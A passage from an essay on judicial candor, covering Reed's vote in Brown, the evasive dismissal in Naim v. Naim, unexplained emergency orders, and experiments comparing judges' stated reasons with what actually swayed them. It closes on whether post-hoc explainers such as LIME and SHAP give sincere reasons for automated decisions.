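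Justice Stanley Reed, a Kentuckian, was the main obstacle to a unanimous decision in *Brown*. In *Supreme Court Law Clerks' Recollections of Brown v. Board of Education* (Fassett, Pollock and colleagues, 2004), his clerk John Fassett recalled arriving in June 1953 to find the previous clerk working on a possible dissent for Reed. Oyez's *1953 Deliberations* records an eight-to-one straw vote in spring 1954. According to HistoryNet, Warren argued to Reed that a majority would strike down segregation anyway, so it would be best for the nation if nobody disagreed in public. Another of Reed's clerks told the historian Richard Kluger that in return Reed asked only that the Court let segregation end gradually.

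Reed signed the opinion. Thurgood Marshall, who had argued for the Black families, was in the courtroom when the justices came in to announce the decision. He later told Hutchinson (2004, *Introduction*) that he had looked at Reed and Reed would not look back, "so I knew it was going to be unanimous".

Warren's opinion was deliberately tactful. Ten days before the announcement he told the justices that it must be short, unemotional "and, above all, non-accusatory", according to American Heritage's *All Deliberate Speed*. He wrote about the harm that segregation did to Black children and said little about why states had imposed it. The law professor Charles Black later defended the decision more bluntly, in a passage Fallon quotes, on the ground that segregation existed "for the very purpose of keeping" a whole race "in an inferior station". If the justices agreed with him, they withheld a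 good reason. But they published another that most of them accepted, and Warren's restraint gave readers no false belief about the law. It did make the opinion easier to attack, and critics targeted the psychological studies it cited as if the case against segregation depended on them.

Justice Robert Jackson drafted a franker opinion, never published, in which he conceded that the usual sources of constitutional law did not clearly condemn segregation and that the Court was changing the law because conditions had changed. Southern politicians would have quoted it. But even without it, about a hundred southern members of Congress accused the Court in 1956 of substituting naked power for law.

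Reed's vote is harder to defend than Warren's tone, because Reed signed reasons he apparently thought wrong. Fallon considers this a breach of the minimal duty of candor, but is inclined to excuse it because *Brown* would have become law whatever Reed did, and a dissent would have done serious harm. Schwartzman replies that the claim that unanimity secured compliance "cannot withstand scrutiny", given the South's massive resistance. By 1964, as Hutchinson notes, fewer than two percent of Black schoolchildren in the South attended school with whites.

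Unanimity may still have helped, though that figure shows it was not enough. A dissent by a southern justice would have given every resisting school board a respectable text to cite. Stephen Ellmann, who defends Reed's vote, concedes that fifty years later it is hard to know whether unanimity made much difference. Reed could not have obtained the benefit of unanimity honestly, because announcing that he disagreed but was deferring to his colleagues would have given the South a dissenter to cite.

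According to Hutchinson, the justices had reached unanimity by separating the right from the remedy. They announced the remedy a year later, in *Brown II*, and told local courts to admit the children "with all deliberate speed". In the opinion, they said time was needed to deal with practical problems such as buildings, buses and district boundaries, and that disagreement with the Court's principles could not justify delay. In private, they had been thinking about white resistance. Notes published by Famous Trials record one justice proposing that they move gradually, "like a glacier".

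This was misleading rather than tactful, because the practical problems were real but readers would have concluded that they explained the delay. Schwartzman quotes Paul Gewirtz, who found it hard to believe that hiding the true reasons produced less resistance than a careful, candid explanation would have. The concealment also hurt the families who had won. If the Court had written that it was delaying because it feared resistance, their lawyers could have answered that threats of trouble do not reduce constitutional rights. The justices said so themselves in 1958, when violence in Little Rock, Arkansas, forced them to address the question.

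Gilbert's speed-limit reasoning also counts against *Brown II*. Judges who expect officials to do less than they are told should demand more than they want. By that reasoning, the Court, which wanted gradual desegregation and expected resistance, should have demanded faster desegregation, but it demanded only the gradual pace it wanted. Marshall told Hutchinson that he was shattered in 1955: "They gave us nothing and they told us to work for it."

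### *Naim v. Naim* and the art of not deciding

A few months after *Brown II*, the Supreme Court received an appeal challenging Virginia's law against interracial marriage. Ham Say Naim, a Chinese sailor, had married a white woman in North Carolina, and a Virginia court had annulled the marriage at her request because Virginia law made it void. Federal law then required the Court to rule on such appeals. In a private memorandum, Justice Felix Frankfurter urged his colleagues not to take the case, arguing that a ruling on interracial marriage would seriously hinder the effort to carry out *Brown*.

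The Court did not mention this. In November 1955 it sent the case back to Virginia, saying the record was too unclear about the couple's connections with the state. Virginia's highest court refused to reopen the case, and in March 1956 the justices let the annulment stand, writing that no federal question was properly before them. The legal scholar Herbert Wechsler called the dismissal "wholly without basis in the law".

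The constitutional theorist Alexander Bickel is the leading defender of such maneuvers. He held that the Court must decide constitutional questions on principle, but that prudence sometimes required it not to decide them at all, since upholding a bad law lends it legitimacy and striking it down too early may provoke defiance. On one reading, which Fallon admits may go too far, Bickel would even let the justices distort the rules of jurisdiction to avoid a decision. Fallon is inclined to accept the argument for rare cases, though he adds that jurisdictional rules often give judges discretion to decline honestly.

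If the justices in *Naim* thought the record was clear enough, they lied about it, and the lie harmed the man whose appeal they were legally bound to decide. The statute also stayed in force until the Court struck it down in 1967, and Virginia police used it in 1958 to arrest Richard and Mildred Loving in their bedroom. School desegregation in the South had hardly begun in 1955, so it is difficult to see how much the evasion protected, though a ruling that year might have slowed desegregation even more.

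Congress has since abolished most mandatory appeals. Justices who want to avoid a question can now usually refuse the case without explanation, so they no longer need to give a false reason for avoiding it.

### Orders without reasons

Judges who give no reasons do not mislead anyone about their reasons, and the Supreme Court does not change the law when it declines to hear a case. But an unexplained emergency order changes what the government may do while a lawsuit continues. The Court issued many emergency orders in 2025, some with a page or two of reasoning and some with none.

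One case concerned deportation to countries other than the deportee's own. Judge Brian Murphy in Boston had ordered the government to give people a chance to say they feared torture there. On June 23 the Supreme Court suspended his order without giving reasons, over a long dissent by three justices. Murphy believed that a related order was still in effect, protecting eight men the government was holding at an American base in Djibouti. The government went back to the Supreme Court, which explained on July 3 that the related order could no longer be enforced. Justice Elena Kagan had dissented in June but agreed with the majority in July. A sentence or two of explanation in the first order could have prevented the confusion.

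Later that month, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court told lower judges that its emergency orders should inform their decisions in similar cases. When an order gives no reasons, those judges must guess why the Court issued it. The majority may have thought that the government would win, that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court, or only that the lower judge's order was too broad.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended unexplained orders in a 2024 case, arguing that an opinion written in haste, before full argument, can lock the Court into a view it would later regret. This is a good reason to write briefly and tentatively, but a weaker reason to write nothing, because the justices could name the ground of the order and add that they might change their minds. In September 2025 Kavanaugh explained his vote to lift limits on immigration stops in Los Angeles. The other justices in the majority did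 not explain theirs, so nobody outside the Court knows whether they shared his reasons.

### Casey, the health care case and the motive nobody should mention

A court that wants to protect its standing must decide whether to admit that motive. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), three justices wrote a joint opinion preserving the core of the right to abortion recognized in *Roe v. Wade*, and two more joined the relevant parts. The opinion relied partly on precedent and partly on the Court's reputation. It said that overruling *Roe* "under fire" without the most compelling reason would "subvert the Court's legitimacy beyond any serious question".

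Scalia called it "frightening" that justices would decide a case differently to show that they could withstand public disapproval, and he saw an "almost czarist arrogance" in their picture of the Court's role. He objected to the motive itself, which the joint opinion had disclosed. Fallon notes that other critics made a separate charge, that some of the *Casey* majority did not believe their legal arguments.

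Hageman concludes that judges should keep such motives to themselves. He contrasts *Casey* with the 2012 health care ruling, and assumes for the sake of argument that Chief Justice Roberts upheld the insurance mandate to protect the Court. If so, Hageman thinks Roberts was right to publish only the tax argument. Hageman argues that it is too much to ask a judge to confess an extralegal motive, and that the confession insults the litigants, damages the Court, encourages other judges to think such motives are normal, and may even turn the motive into law.

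The last point has some force, since after *Casey* lawyers could cite the Court's concern for its own standing as a factor in whether to overrule a precedent. The joint opinion was also somewhat self-defeating. It stated that people must be able to accept the Court's decisions as "grounded truly in principle", but then gave the need to look principled as a reason for the decision, which would make it harder for readers to believe the decision was principled.

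But Scalia could attack the reason because it was published. Thirty years later, when the Court overruled *Roe* and *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the majority could reject it, declaring that concern about public reaction must not affect the Court's decisions. The 2012 dissenters could attack only the tax argument. If Roberts was really worried about the Court's reputation, nobody in the case could argue that the worry was improper, or that upholding the law would damage the Court more.

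Whether Hageman's advice requires lying also depends on whether the judge believes the legal argument she gives, which he leaves open. If Roberts believed the tax argument was sufficient, he could omit his other motive without saying anything he disbelieved. But Hageman accepts the presumption against insincerity only for legal reasoning, and tells a judge who relied on something else to justify the result with legal reasoning anyway. If she has only an extralegal reason and thinks every available legal argument fails, he is telling her to lie. She would do better to treat candor as a restraint, as David Shapiro did, and give up the result.

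### Does candor cost public support?

The prudential defense assumes that frankness makes people less willing to accept a court's authority. The justices seem to worry about this more than they once did. MacDonnell cites the political scientist Dion Farganis, who found that the Court mentioned its institutional legitimacy nine times before *Brown* and seventy-one times between 1954 and 2009.

The public is less naive than the worry implies. In a New York Times and CBS News poll in June 2012, weeks before the health care ruling, three quarters of respondents thought the justices sometimes let personal or political views influence their decisions, and only one in eight thought they relied on legal analysis alone. In *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?* (2011), James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira used a nationally representative survey and found that Americans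 know judges have discretion but support the Court anyway, because they believe judges use it in a principled and sincere way. The survey does not show whether belief in the judges' sincerity produces support or support produces the belief, but it does suggest that a court can admit to making choices without losing public support.

Experiments support the prudential side somewhat more. In *Shattering the Myth of Legality* (2006), Vanessa Baird and Amy Gangl had participants read news accounts of a Supreme Court decision. Those who read that the justices had followed legal guidelines thought the process was fairer than those who read that politics had driven the decision. Farganis tested the effect of the opinion's own reasons. He concluded, in a passage MacDonnell quotes, that "reasons matter, but not as much as some might think", and that justices may sometimes soften their opinions unnecessarily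 for fear of a backlash.

Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich (2011) showed seven hundred participants three court decisions, each with one of four styles of reasoning, and asked them to judge how the court had reached its decision, regardless of whether they liked the result. Participants generally rated the court highly when they liked the outcome and poorly when they did not. The style of reasoning affected their ratings only when they disliked the outcome. This is not enough to justify evasive opinions, but it offers some support, since a court worried about the reaction to its decision is writing for people who dislike the outcome.

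The reaction to the health care ruling followed the same pattern. Roberts's reasoning was the same for Republicans and Democrats, but in Pew Research Center polls from April to July 2012, the share with a favorable view of the Court fell from 56 to 38 percent among Republicans and rose from 52 to 64 percent among Democrats.

None of these studies compares a sincere opinion with an insincere one, and they could hardly do so, because the reader sees the same words in either case. They vary the content of the reasons or the description of the motive and measure attitudes, often minutes after a participant has read a summary. A southern school board deciding in 1955 whether to defy a federal court was in a very different position from these participants.

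A concealed motive may also be exposed. In 2012, reports that Roberts had acted politically in the health care case leaked less than a week after the ruling. Dino Christenson and David Glick (2015) surveyed the same people before and after the ruling, and compared those who had encountered such reports with otherwise similar people who had not. The reports reduced the Court's legitimacy in the eyes of those who encountered them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank opinion would lower public support for a court by two points, while an evasive one would lower it by eight points if exposed and not at all if it stayed secret. Evasion would then protect the court only if the chance of exposure were below one in four.

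### When the law itself is gravely unjust

Even defenders of candor make an exception for some unjust laws. David Shapiro imagined a statute that cruelly discriminates by race, in a place whose constitution offers no honest ground for striking it down. Schwartzman says a judge there could apply the statute, openly reject it, resign, or subvert it with false claims about what the law requires. He cites Robert Cover's *Justice Accused* (1975), a study of American judges who opposed slavery but had to apply the law that protected it.

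Most of the judges Cover studied applied the law. In 1851 Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, who disliked slavery, refused to free Thomas Sims, who had escaped from Georgia to Boston, and federal officers sent Sims back. Cover found that judges in this position tended to exaggerate how tightly the law bound them and to place the responsibility elsewhere. If he is right, judges who obeyed an unjust law also shaded their opinions, in ways that eased their consciences. Ronald Dworkin, reviewing Cover's book, argued that the law had given them better grounds for freeing people than they admitted. A judge should therefore look hard for honest legal grounds to prevent an injustice before she considers a dishonest opinion.

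A judge can apply an unjust law without disguising anything. In 2004 Paul Cassell, a federal judge in Utah, sentenced Weldon Angelos to fifty-five years for marijuana sales during which he had carried or kept a gun. Cassell wrote that the mandatory sentence was unjust, cruel and even irrational, and he urged the president to shorten it. Cassell's candor helped Angelos's supporters argue for his release, but Angelos still spent twelve years in prison, until 2016.

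Open refusal would have led to a quick appeal and, most likely, the same sentence from another judge. Similarly, when the Wisconsin Supreme Court declared the federal Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional in the 1850s and freed a man who had helped a fugitive escape, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed it in 1859. Resignation does even less for the prisoner. J. Lawrence Irving, a federal judge in San Diego, resigned in 1990 because he would not go on imposing sentences he thought unjust, but other judges then imposed them.

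Subversion can work where these fail, since a higher court may not notice a false finding or a strained reading of a procedural rule. Paul Butler, in *When Judges Lie (and When They Should)* (2007), argued that judges should sometimes lie to prevent extreme injustice. Fallon agrees, but only if the injustice is very grave and the judge has no other means of preventing it. He treats candor as an ordinarily binding moral duty that a weightier duty can displace.

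Fallon's real examples are appeals from southern courts during segregation by Black defendants, some of whom faced execution. State judges would refuse to consider a defendant's federal rights because he had broken a state procedural rule, which normally prevented the Supreme Court from reviewing the case. The justices sometimes reviewed such cases anyway, on doubtful legal grounds. Henry Hart, the leading expert on federal courts, said of one such case that "sometimes, you just have to do the right thing".

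The supposedly doubtful grounds were sometimes plausible, as in *Reece v. Georgia* (1955), one of the decisions Fallon cites. Amos Reece, who was sentenced to death, objected that the county had kept Black people off the grand jury that charged him. Georgia replied that he should have objected before the grand jury acted, but he had no lawyer until the day after it charged him. The Supreme Court held that the state had to give him a fair chance to object. A judge could easily have believed that and had no reason to lie.

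Butler and Fallon are right that a judge should lie when no honest argument will work and she would otherwise help kill someone under a racist law. She wrongs her readers, but that wrong is small compared with the one she prevents. MacDonnell sees the appeal of this view but points out that the public cannot easily tell a judge who lies out of compassion from one who lies for political gain.

An exception that lets judges misstate the law to prevent grave injustice is hard to keep narrow, because judges disagree about which laws are gravely unjust. One judge may think that abortion is killing, and another that forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy is an outrage, and each could sincerely conclude that the exception applies. Neither can say in her opinion that she is using it, so no higher court can correct her if she is wrong to do so. Her false statement of law also remains in the published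 case law, where other judges may apply it to people she never thought about.

Fallon tries to limit the exception by denying it to appeals judges who join a bad opinion to prevent a worse one. If they qualified, he argues, the duty would mean little. Yet he is inclined to excuse Reed's vote in *Brown* and to credit Bickel's case for evasive decisions like *Naim*. A justice who bends the law in a death penalty appeal deceives the public to save the condemned man, whereas the justices in *Naim* sacrificed the person in front of them to protect the Court's position in a larger struggle. An exception limited to protecting someone from the unjust law itself, when no honest ground is available, would cover the death penalty appeal but not *Naim*. It would not clearly cover Reed's vote, since the children would have won without it.

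The limit matters because judges easily see a threat to their own power as a threat to justice. In *Kirk* (2010), the High Court of Australia held that no state could strip its supreme court of the power to correct certain legal errors by officials and lower courts, reasoning that this power was part of what "Supreme Court" meant when the constitution was written. Jeffrey Goldsworthy, in *Limits of Judicial Fidelity to Law* (2011), finds the claim implausible, because nobody had noticed this supposed meaning in more than a century, while legislatures passed numerous laws that contradicted it. The judges may still have believed it. If they did not, their purpose of stopping governments from putting officials beyond the reach of law was admirable. But they could have defended the power openly on that ground and let Australians argue about whether their constitution protects it.

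## Judges who are unsure of their reasons or cannot see them

The Australian judges in *Kirk* may have believed their implausible account of what "Supreme Court" once meant. Judges can also be wrong about their own motives. Suppose the eviction judge does not know that she dislikes the landlord. She writes that he loses because he gave the tenant two days less notice than required, but she would have excused the two days for a landlord she liked. She has misinformed readers about her motive without lying to them.

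### Believing that one believes

In a footnote to his definition of sincerity, Schwartzman concedes that a more accurate version would require a speaker only to *believe that she believes* what she says. A speaker who reports what she takes to be her view is then sincere even if she unconsciously holds the opposite one, and a speaker who reports the opposite is insincere even if she happens to state what she really believes. He sets this complication aside because he doubts his argument depends on it.

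He is probably right about claims of sufficiency. A judge who thinks a short notice defeats the landlord's claim can reread the statute and see whether the argument still convinces her. But a claim of motive is about what led her to her decision, and she can't learn that from the statute. The complication also matters to Schwartzman's own argument from scrutiny, because an honest mistake hides the "actual grounds" of a decision just as a lie does.

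Stuart Hampshire's stricter ideal of sincerity as singleness of mind requires a person to hold her belief without reservation, confusion or inner conflict, and to keep checking herself for inconsistencies. This would be an unworkable duty for judges. In a close appeal, a good judge often thinks the winning argument only somewhat better than the losing one, so she would have to stop deciding such cases or pretend to be certain. But Hampshire's ideal treats failing to examine oneself as a fault, and Schwartzman's definition does not. Under that definition, a judge who never wondered whether the landlord's manner had affected her is as sincere as one who wondered and honestly concluded that it had not.

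### Altman's case against introspection

Scott Altman suggests in *Beyond Candor* that judges should perhaps be candid without being introspective. He calls judges candid if they are never consciously duplicitous, and introspective if they critically examine their own mental states for error and self-deception. Most commentators would tell the eviction judge to examine herself more closely, but Altman argues that this might make her a worse judge.

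Altman compares imaginary judges who have different ideas of their job. When Houdini dislikes a rule, he looks for any argument against it that other lawyers will tolerate, and he publishes that argument whether or not it convinces him. Hapless believes that the law settles nearly every case and that he must give his real reasons. He can evade a rule only if he doesn't notice that he is doing so, which Altman compares to a magician having to fool herself as well as the audience. This is difficult, so Hapless sometimes gives up and follows a rule he dislikes. Altman concludes that belief in the law's power to bind judges is exaggerated but "partially self-fulfilling", because it becomes more accurate when judges hold it.

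He illustrates the exaggeration with invented numbers. Suppose judges of every political view would agree about what the law requires in 70 percent of cases but believe they would agree in 90 percent. Then in one case in five, a judge thinks she is following the law when other sincere judges would decide differently.

In Altman's example, Bob gives a party and tells his pregnant fourteen-year-old niece to help herself to a martini. Prosecutors charge him with two counts of serving alcohol to a minor, one for her and one for the fetus. Judge A, who supports abortion rights, finds both counts easy, convicting on the first and acquitting on the second. Judge B, who strongly favors protecting people accused of crimes, finds both counts uncertain. Altman thinks the law is clear about the niece and unclear about the fetus. Each judge has therefore misjudged how clear the law is on one count, perhaps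 because of her politics.

Introspection might correct both mistakes. B might notice that nearly everyone else thinks the statute covers the niece, and convict. A might admit that the statute doesn't settle the second count, and give her moral reasons for acquitting. But introspection might instead move both judges closer to Houdini. B might feel too strongly to convict, and would then be knowingly defying a rule she had previously only misread. A might decide that she can't publish her real reason, and invent another.

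Altman thinks it is risky for judges to learn even just how often they go wrong, without learning in which cases. People who keep failing at a task often redefine success, so a judge who learns that she fails in one case in five might stop trying to follow the law. Judges who expected to find gaps in the rules might also look for more of them, and the 70 percent would shrink.

Altman can't use this argument to persuade judges. A judge who accepted it would learn that she overestimates how far the law binds her, and he argues that she may do better without knowing this. He calls such a justification *nontransparent*, meaning that people who accept it become less able to do what it recommends. He compares it to telling a couple that the child trapped under a fallen tree is their daughter so that fear might give them the strength to lift the tree, a trick that stops working once someone explains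 it to them.

He proposes only that scholars stop urging judges to introspect, not that anyone deceive judges. He considers this the least bad option and suspects that his theory has little bearing on Supreme Court justices in constitutional cases.

Heriot (1991), in *Way Beyond Candor*, replied that Altman's fears were speculative and that the opposite effects were just as plausible. A judge who discovers that she has been evading a rule may resolve to stop, and one who learns that the law settles fewer cases than she thought may be dismayed and look less hard for ambiguities. Heriot also argued that Altman's respect for rules counts against him. Altman thinks judges should normally follow a legal rule unless the result would be very bad, because rules lose their benefits if judges reconsider them in every case. Heriot pointed out that "Seek the truth" is also a rule, and that Altman had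 not shown that following it here would have very bad results.

Heriot's first objection is enough to defeat a policy of discouraging self-examination, though it doesn't show that self-examination helps. Later evidence supports Altman's premise that judges' ideas about their task affect how they decide. *Judicial Decision Making*, a researcher's summary of several experiments, describes one in which sympathy for a litigant unconsciously influenced how judges interpreted the law. Instructing them to follow the plain meaning of the text significantly reduced this influence. A judge like Hapless would respond this way. But the instruction did not require keeping the judges ignorant of their own minds, so a court could get this benefit without accepting the rest of Altman's argument.

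Fallon's ideal of candor also calls for a searching inquiry, but into legal and factual arguments. Judge A could meet this ideal by looking for the best case that a fetus is "under the age of eighteen", without considering her views on abortion. If she found the statute unclear, she would correct her mistake without having to face an embarrassing motive. Some of Altman's worry would remain, since Judge A might get into the habit of looking for gaps.

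A judge who meets the ideal also discloses the moral and policy judgments that moved her, which she can do only if she is aware of them. But Fallon's minimum obligations do not normally require this disclosure, so a judge who honestly fails to notice her motive at worst falls short of the ideal.

### A general on appeal

Altman had little direct evidence that judges misunderstand their own decisions. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn tested whether the reasons judges state match what influences their decisions. Thirty-two U.S. federal judges attending a program at Harvard spent 55 minutes deciding a mock appeal. They read the documents on tablets that logged what they opened, then wrote a short summary of their reasons.

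The case file, reproduced in the study's *Online Appendix* (2026), closely followed a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an allied army in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries, knowing that it was shelling and sniping at civilians. The trial court sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting the army's crimes. The appeal concerned only whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at a crime, and both sides agreed that he must go free if it does.

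The researchers varied the precedent that judges received and the identity of the general. Some judges received a precedent in which the tribunal's appeal judges had described aiding and abetting as "specifically directed" help while contrasting it with another kind of liability. Others received one in which the appeal judges had held that the help did not have to be specifically directed. The general was either Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired the United Serbia Party, or Ante Horvat, a Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission and whose brief expressed deep regret for the bloodshed.

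The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percentage points. A gap that large would have arisen less than one time in a hundred if the defendant had made no difference. Law professors surveyed for the study had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, and none mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

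Discussing the precedent did not by itself make the judges' stated reasons inaccurate, since a judge who rejects a precedent still has to explain why it doesn't apply. Their silence about the defendant is more troubling. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools in the same experiment. The judges' decisions followed their sympathies rather than the law, while the students' did the reverse. The precedent was therefore clear enough for someone with legal training to use, and years on the bench had not kept sympathy from influencing the judges.

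Later experiments had mixed results. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which 299 judges from seven countries decided a similar appeal. It found a barely detectable effect of precedent, which it estimated to be smaller than the effect of the defendant's legally irrelevant traits. But *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found no effect of sympathy when 61 federal judges decided a car accident case, and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. The earlier experiment's 45-point gap came from one unusual case and about sixteen judges per defendant, so it is not an estimate of how often sympathy decides real cases.

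In experiments reported in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) confirmed that factors outside the law could sway serving Chinese judges, then showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalize the biased result. Liu and Li assume that judges rarely reveal an influence they know to be improper. But the pattern they found would look the same if the judges didn't know about the influence, because a technique that one judge chooses to hide it might sincerely convince another who is unaware of it.

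A judge's stated reasons can also omit a respectable influence. China prohibits judges from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in past surveys most of its judges said that precedent played at most a marginal role. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that precedent seemed to influence them significantly. The judges usually read the earlier cases before the statutes and spent more time on them, but rarely mentioned them in their reasons. They must have known that they had read the cases, though perhaps not how much they had been influenced. Their silence is easier to excuse than silence about the influence of a defendant's politics, because the prohibition gave them a reason for it and informed readers know about the prohibition.

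### From thirty-two judges to one opinion

Experiments like these compare groups and cannot show whether any particular judge misreported her reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of judges would uphold Vuković's conviction and 35 percent would uphold Horvat's. Then, of every 80 judges who upheld Vuković's conviction, at least 45 would not have upheld Horvat's under the same law, while as many as 35 might have upheld either one. Both kinds of judge could have written the same paragraph of reasons. A judge who said she had decided purely on the law might be right, but she couldn't check, because she saw only one defendant.

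A judge who would have freed Horvat may still have stated her motivating reason correctly. Vuković's politics may only have led her to read the prosecution's brief more generously, as a newspaper column might have led Chief Justice Roberts to reread the tax argument. She would be mistaken about what she would otherwise have done, and would sincerely but wrongly say that any general would have lost this appeal.

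The experiment also can't show which difference between the two men mattered. Horvat had expressed regret, but according to the file, he had also worked with NATO to enforce a no-fly zone against the Serbs. A few judges may have thought this relevant to his guilt without saying so. The judges' decisions also would not send anyone to prison. Judges writing a full opinion in a real appeal, with colleagues and clerks to question their drafts, might have noticed more.

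A judge who knows about this research has good reason to distrust her own account of her motives. She can still write that a short notice is enough to defeat the landlord's claim. But to be sincere, she should hesitate to add that nothing else moved her, because she no longer has good grounds for believing it. To consider whether the landlord's manner influenced her, she can ask herself whether she would have excused the two days for a more polite landlord, though her answer may be wrong.

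Changing when a judge writes her reasons may help more. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, exposed Chinese judges to a biasing stimulus about a defendant. Those who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than those who decided immediately. A compulsory pause for thought had a similar effect, but delegating the writing reinforced the bias. None of this required the judges to uncover their hidden motives, so Altman would have little reason to object.

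### When a judge does not know what she ought to do

Some judges understand their own thinking well enough but are unsure how to decide. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) discusses *normative uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain even when one knows all the facts. She argues that a conscientious judge who deals rationally with this uncertainty often can't give reasons that match how she actually decided. Cox is responding to the argument that people rather than machines should decide cases because only people can give such reasons.

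Her example is a lawsuit before a Judge Hugh Mann. An empty self-driving car is careening toward a crowded intersection. Turner, a cybersecurity researcher, hacks into it and makes it swerve, knowing it will hit a cyclist named Primo. Primo sues her. Turner relies on public necessity, a defense for people who cause harm in order to prevent a public disaster. On the conventional view, it is a complete defense, but on a rival view it does not excuse someone who used another person merely as a means of saving others. Mann thinks the two views are equally likely to be right, and that a mistake would be equally serious either way. He flips a coin, which Cox says he can rationally do, and Turner wins.

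| Mann's ruling | If the conventional view is right | If the rival view is right |
|---|---|---|
| **For Primo**, because Turner used him as a means | Obviously wrong | Right |
| **For Turner**, because necessity is a complete defense | Right | Obviously wrong |
| **For Turner**, with the coin flip disclosed | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

Mann has an even chance of issuing the right ruling if he says nothing about the coin, but his ruling is certain to be wrong if he discloses it, because neither view treats this as a case to settle by chance. Disclosure would defeat his aim of ruling correctly. Cox argues that disclosure would also defeat this aim if Mann broke the tie by asking which party could better bear the loss, and often would if he leaned toward one view.

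Cox's result holds only if both of Mann's views give sincerity little weight, although she says her argument doesn't depend on whether judges may conceal their reasons. The two views are supposed to cover everything a judge ought to do, all things considered. If they include even Schwartzman's modest duty of sincerity, Mann's ruling would be wrong even though he doesn't mention the coin, because he would be presenting the conventional defense as sufficient when he thinks there is only an even chance that it is. The middle row of the table would then read "wrong" in both columns.

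The answer is supposed to be obvious on both views, which is also odd, because Cox quotes descriptions of the law of public necessity as "obscure" and "in a state of flux". Under a sensible version of either view, a judge could admit that the question is difficult.

A judge who is unsure how to rule should not decide by flipping a coin, whether openly or in secret. In 2007, Virginia's highest court removed a judge, Michael Shull, partly because he had tossed a coin in court to settle which parent would have a child at Christmas.

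Mann could write an honest opinion for Turner if he instead adopted a policy of following the conventional view whenever he can't choose, because people rely on settled law. He could then write that the objections to the complete defense are serious but have not persuaded him to depart from it. If the conventional view is right, this opinion applies the right rule and reaches the right result, and its only fault is that it expresses too much doubt. If the rival view is right, the opinion is no worse than the ruling he planned, and he would believe everything in the opinion.

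Courts can openly invoke several existing rules for resolving doubt. For instance, they may interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Roberts relied on a similar rule when he adopted an interpretation that saved the health care law.

Sincerity can be a harder problem when a judge thinks one answer is more likely than the other. Suppose the eviction judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the landlord's notice was valid. She also thinks that wrongly evicting a family is three times as bad as wrongly making a landlord serve a new notice. The expected harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if she rules for the landlord and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she rules for the tenant. She therefore rules for the tenant, although she thinks the landlord is probably right about the law. If she writes that the notice was invalid, she asserts something she thinks is probably false.

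She could instead write that the question is close and that she has resolved her doubt against eviction because a wrongful eviction would do more harm than wrongly letting the tenant stay. The landlord could then argue on appeal that the law does not let judges weigh mistakes this way. If she already believes the law does not allow it, she shouldn't decide the case this way, and concealing her reasoning would only prevent a higher court from correcting her.

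Cox points out that doubt can stay hidden in easy cases too. A judge in an eviction case may be unsure which of two theories of her job is correct, but if both favor the tenant, her opinion need not show which one she would follow when they conflict. She can disclose her doubt in one sentence, by writing that the tenant wins on either theory and that she has not chosen between them. Courts often write this about competing legal tests, and the next litigant then knows to prepare for both.

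## Whether a machine's reasons can be sincere or insincere

A judge who is wrong about her own motives is still sincere if she believes what she writes about them. That standard is harder to apply to software's reasons. Courts already let software make some small decisions. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) reports that in England, if a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. Other software can produce a page of reasons along with its decision, and the person who loses may want to know whether the decision was actually based on them.

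### One appeal, three arrangements

Suppose Dora Lane loses her disability payments because she missed a medical examination. She can get them back if she had good cause for missing it, so she appeals, arguing that she had moved and the appointment letter went to her old address. The regulations require claimants to report a move within fourteen days, and those who report late cannot cite a misdirected letter as good cause. Lane took thirty days. Her file also lists three earlier appeals, which are legally irrelevant. The benefits office could automate the decision on her appeal in three ways.

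The office could use a predictive model to decide appeals and a separate program to explain the decisions. Engineers build the model from thousands of past appeals, recording each as a row of numbers, such as the days taken to report a move and the number of earlier appeals, together with the tribunal's ruling. A training procedure then adjusts a formula until its outputs match those rulings as closely as possible. Suppose the formula gives a 30 percent chance that a tribunal would allow Lane's appeal. The office allows only appeals that score above 50 percent, so she loses. The formula may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and even its designers cannot tell by reading it why it gave 30 percent.

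The explaining program does not look inside the model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, describe a leading one called LIME. It makes many altered copies of Lane's file, notes the model's output for each, and looks for a simple weighted sum that gives similar outputs. In symbols, it chooses the simple formula g that minimizes

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

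Here f is the original model, z is an altered file, π(z) increases with that file's similarity to Lane's, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The factors with the largest weights in g become the explanation.

SHAP, a rival program, divides the credit for an output among the factors. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate this with a shared taxi. The ride costs $10 if Alice books alone, $15 if Bob books alone, and $20 if they share. Bob's fare is higher because his customer rating is worse. If Alice books first, each adds $10 to the fare. If Bob books first, he adds $15 and she adds $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50. SHAP treats the facts in Lane's file as the passengers and the model's output as the fare.

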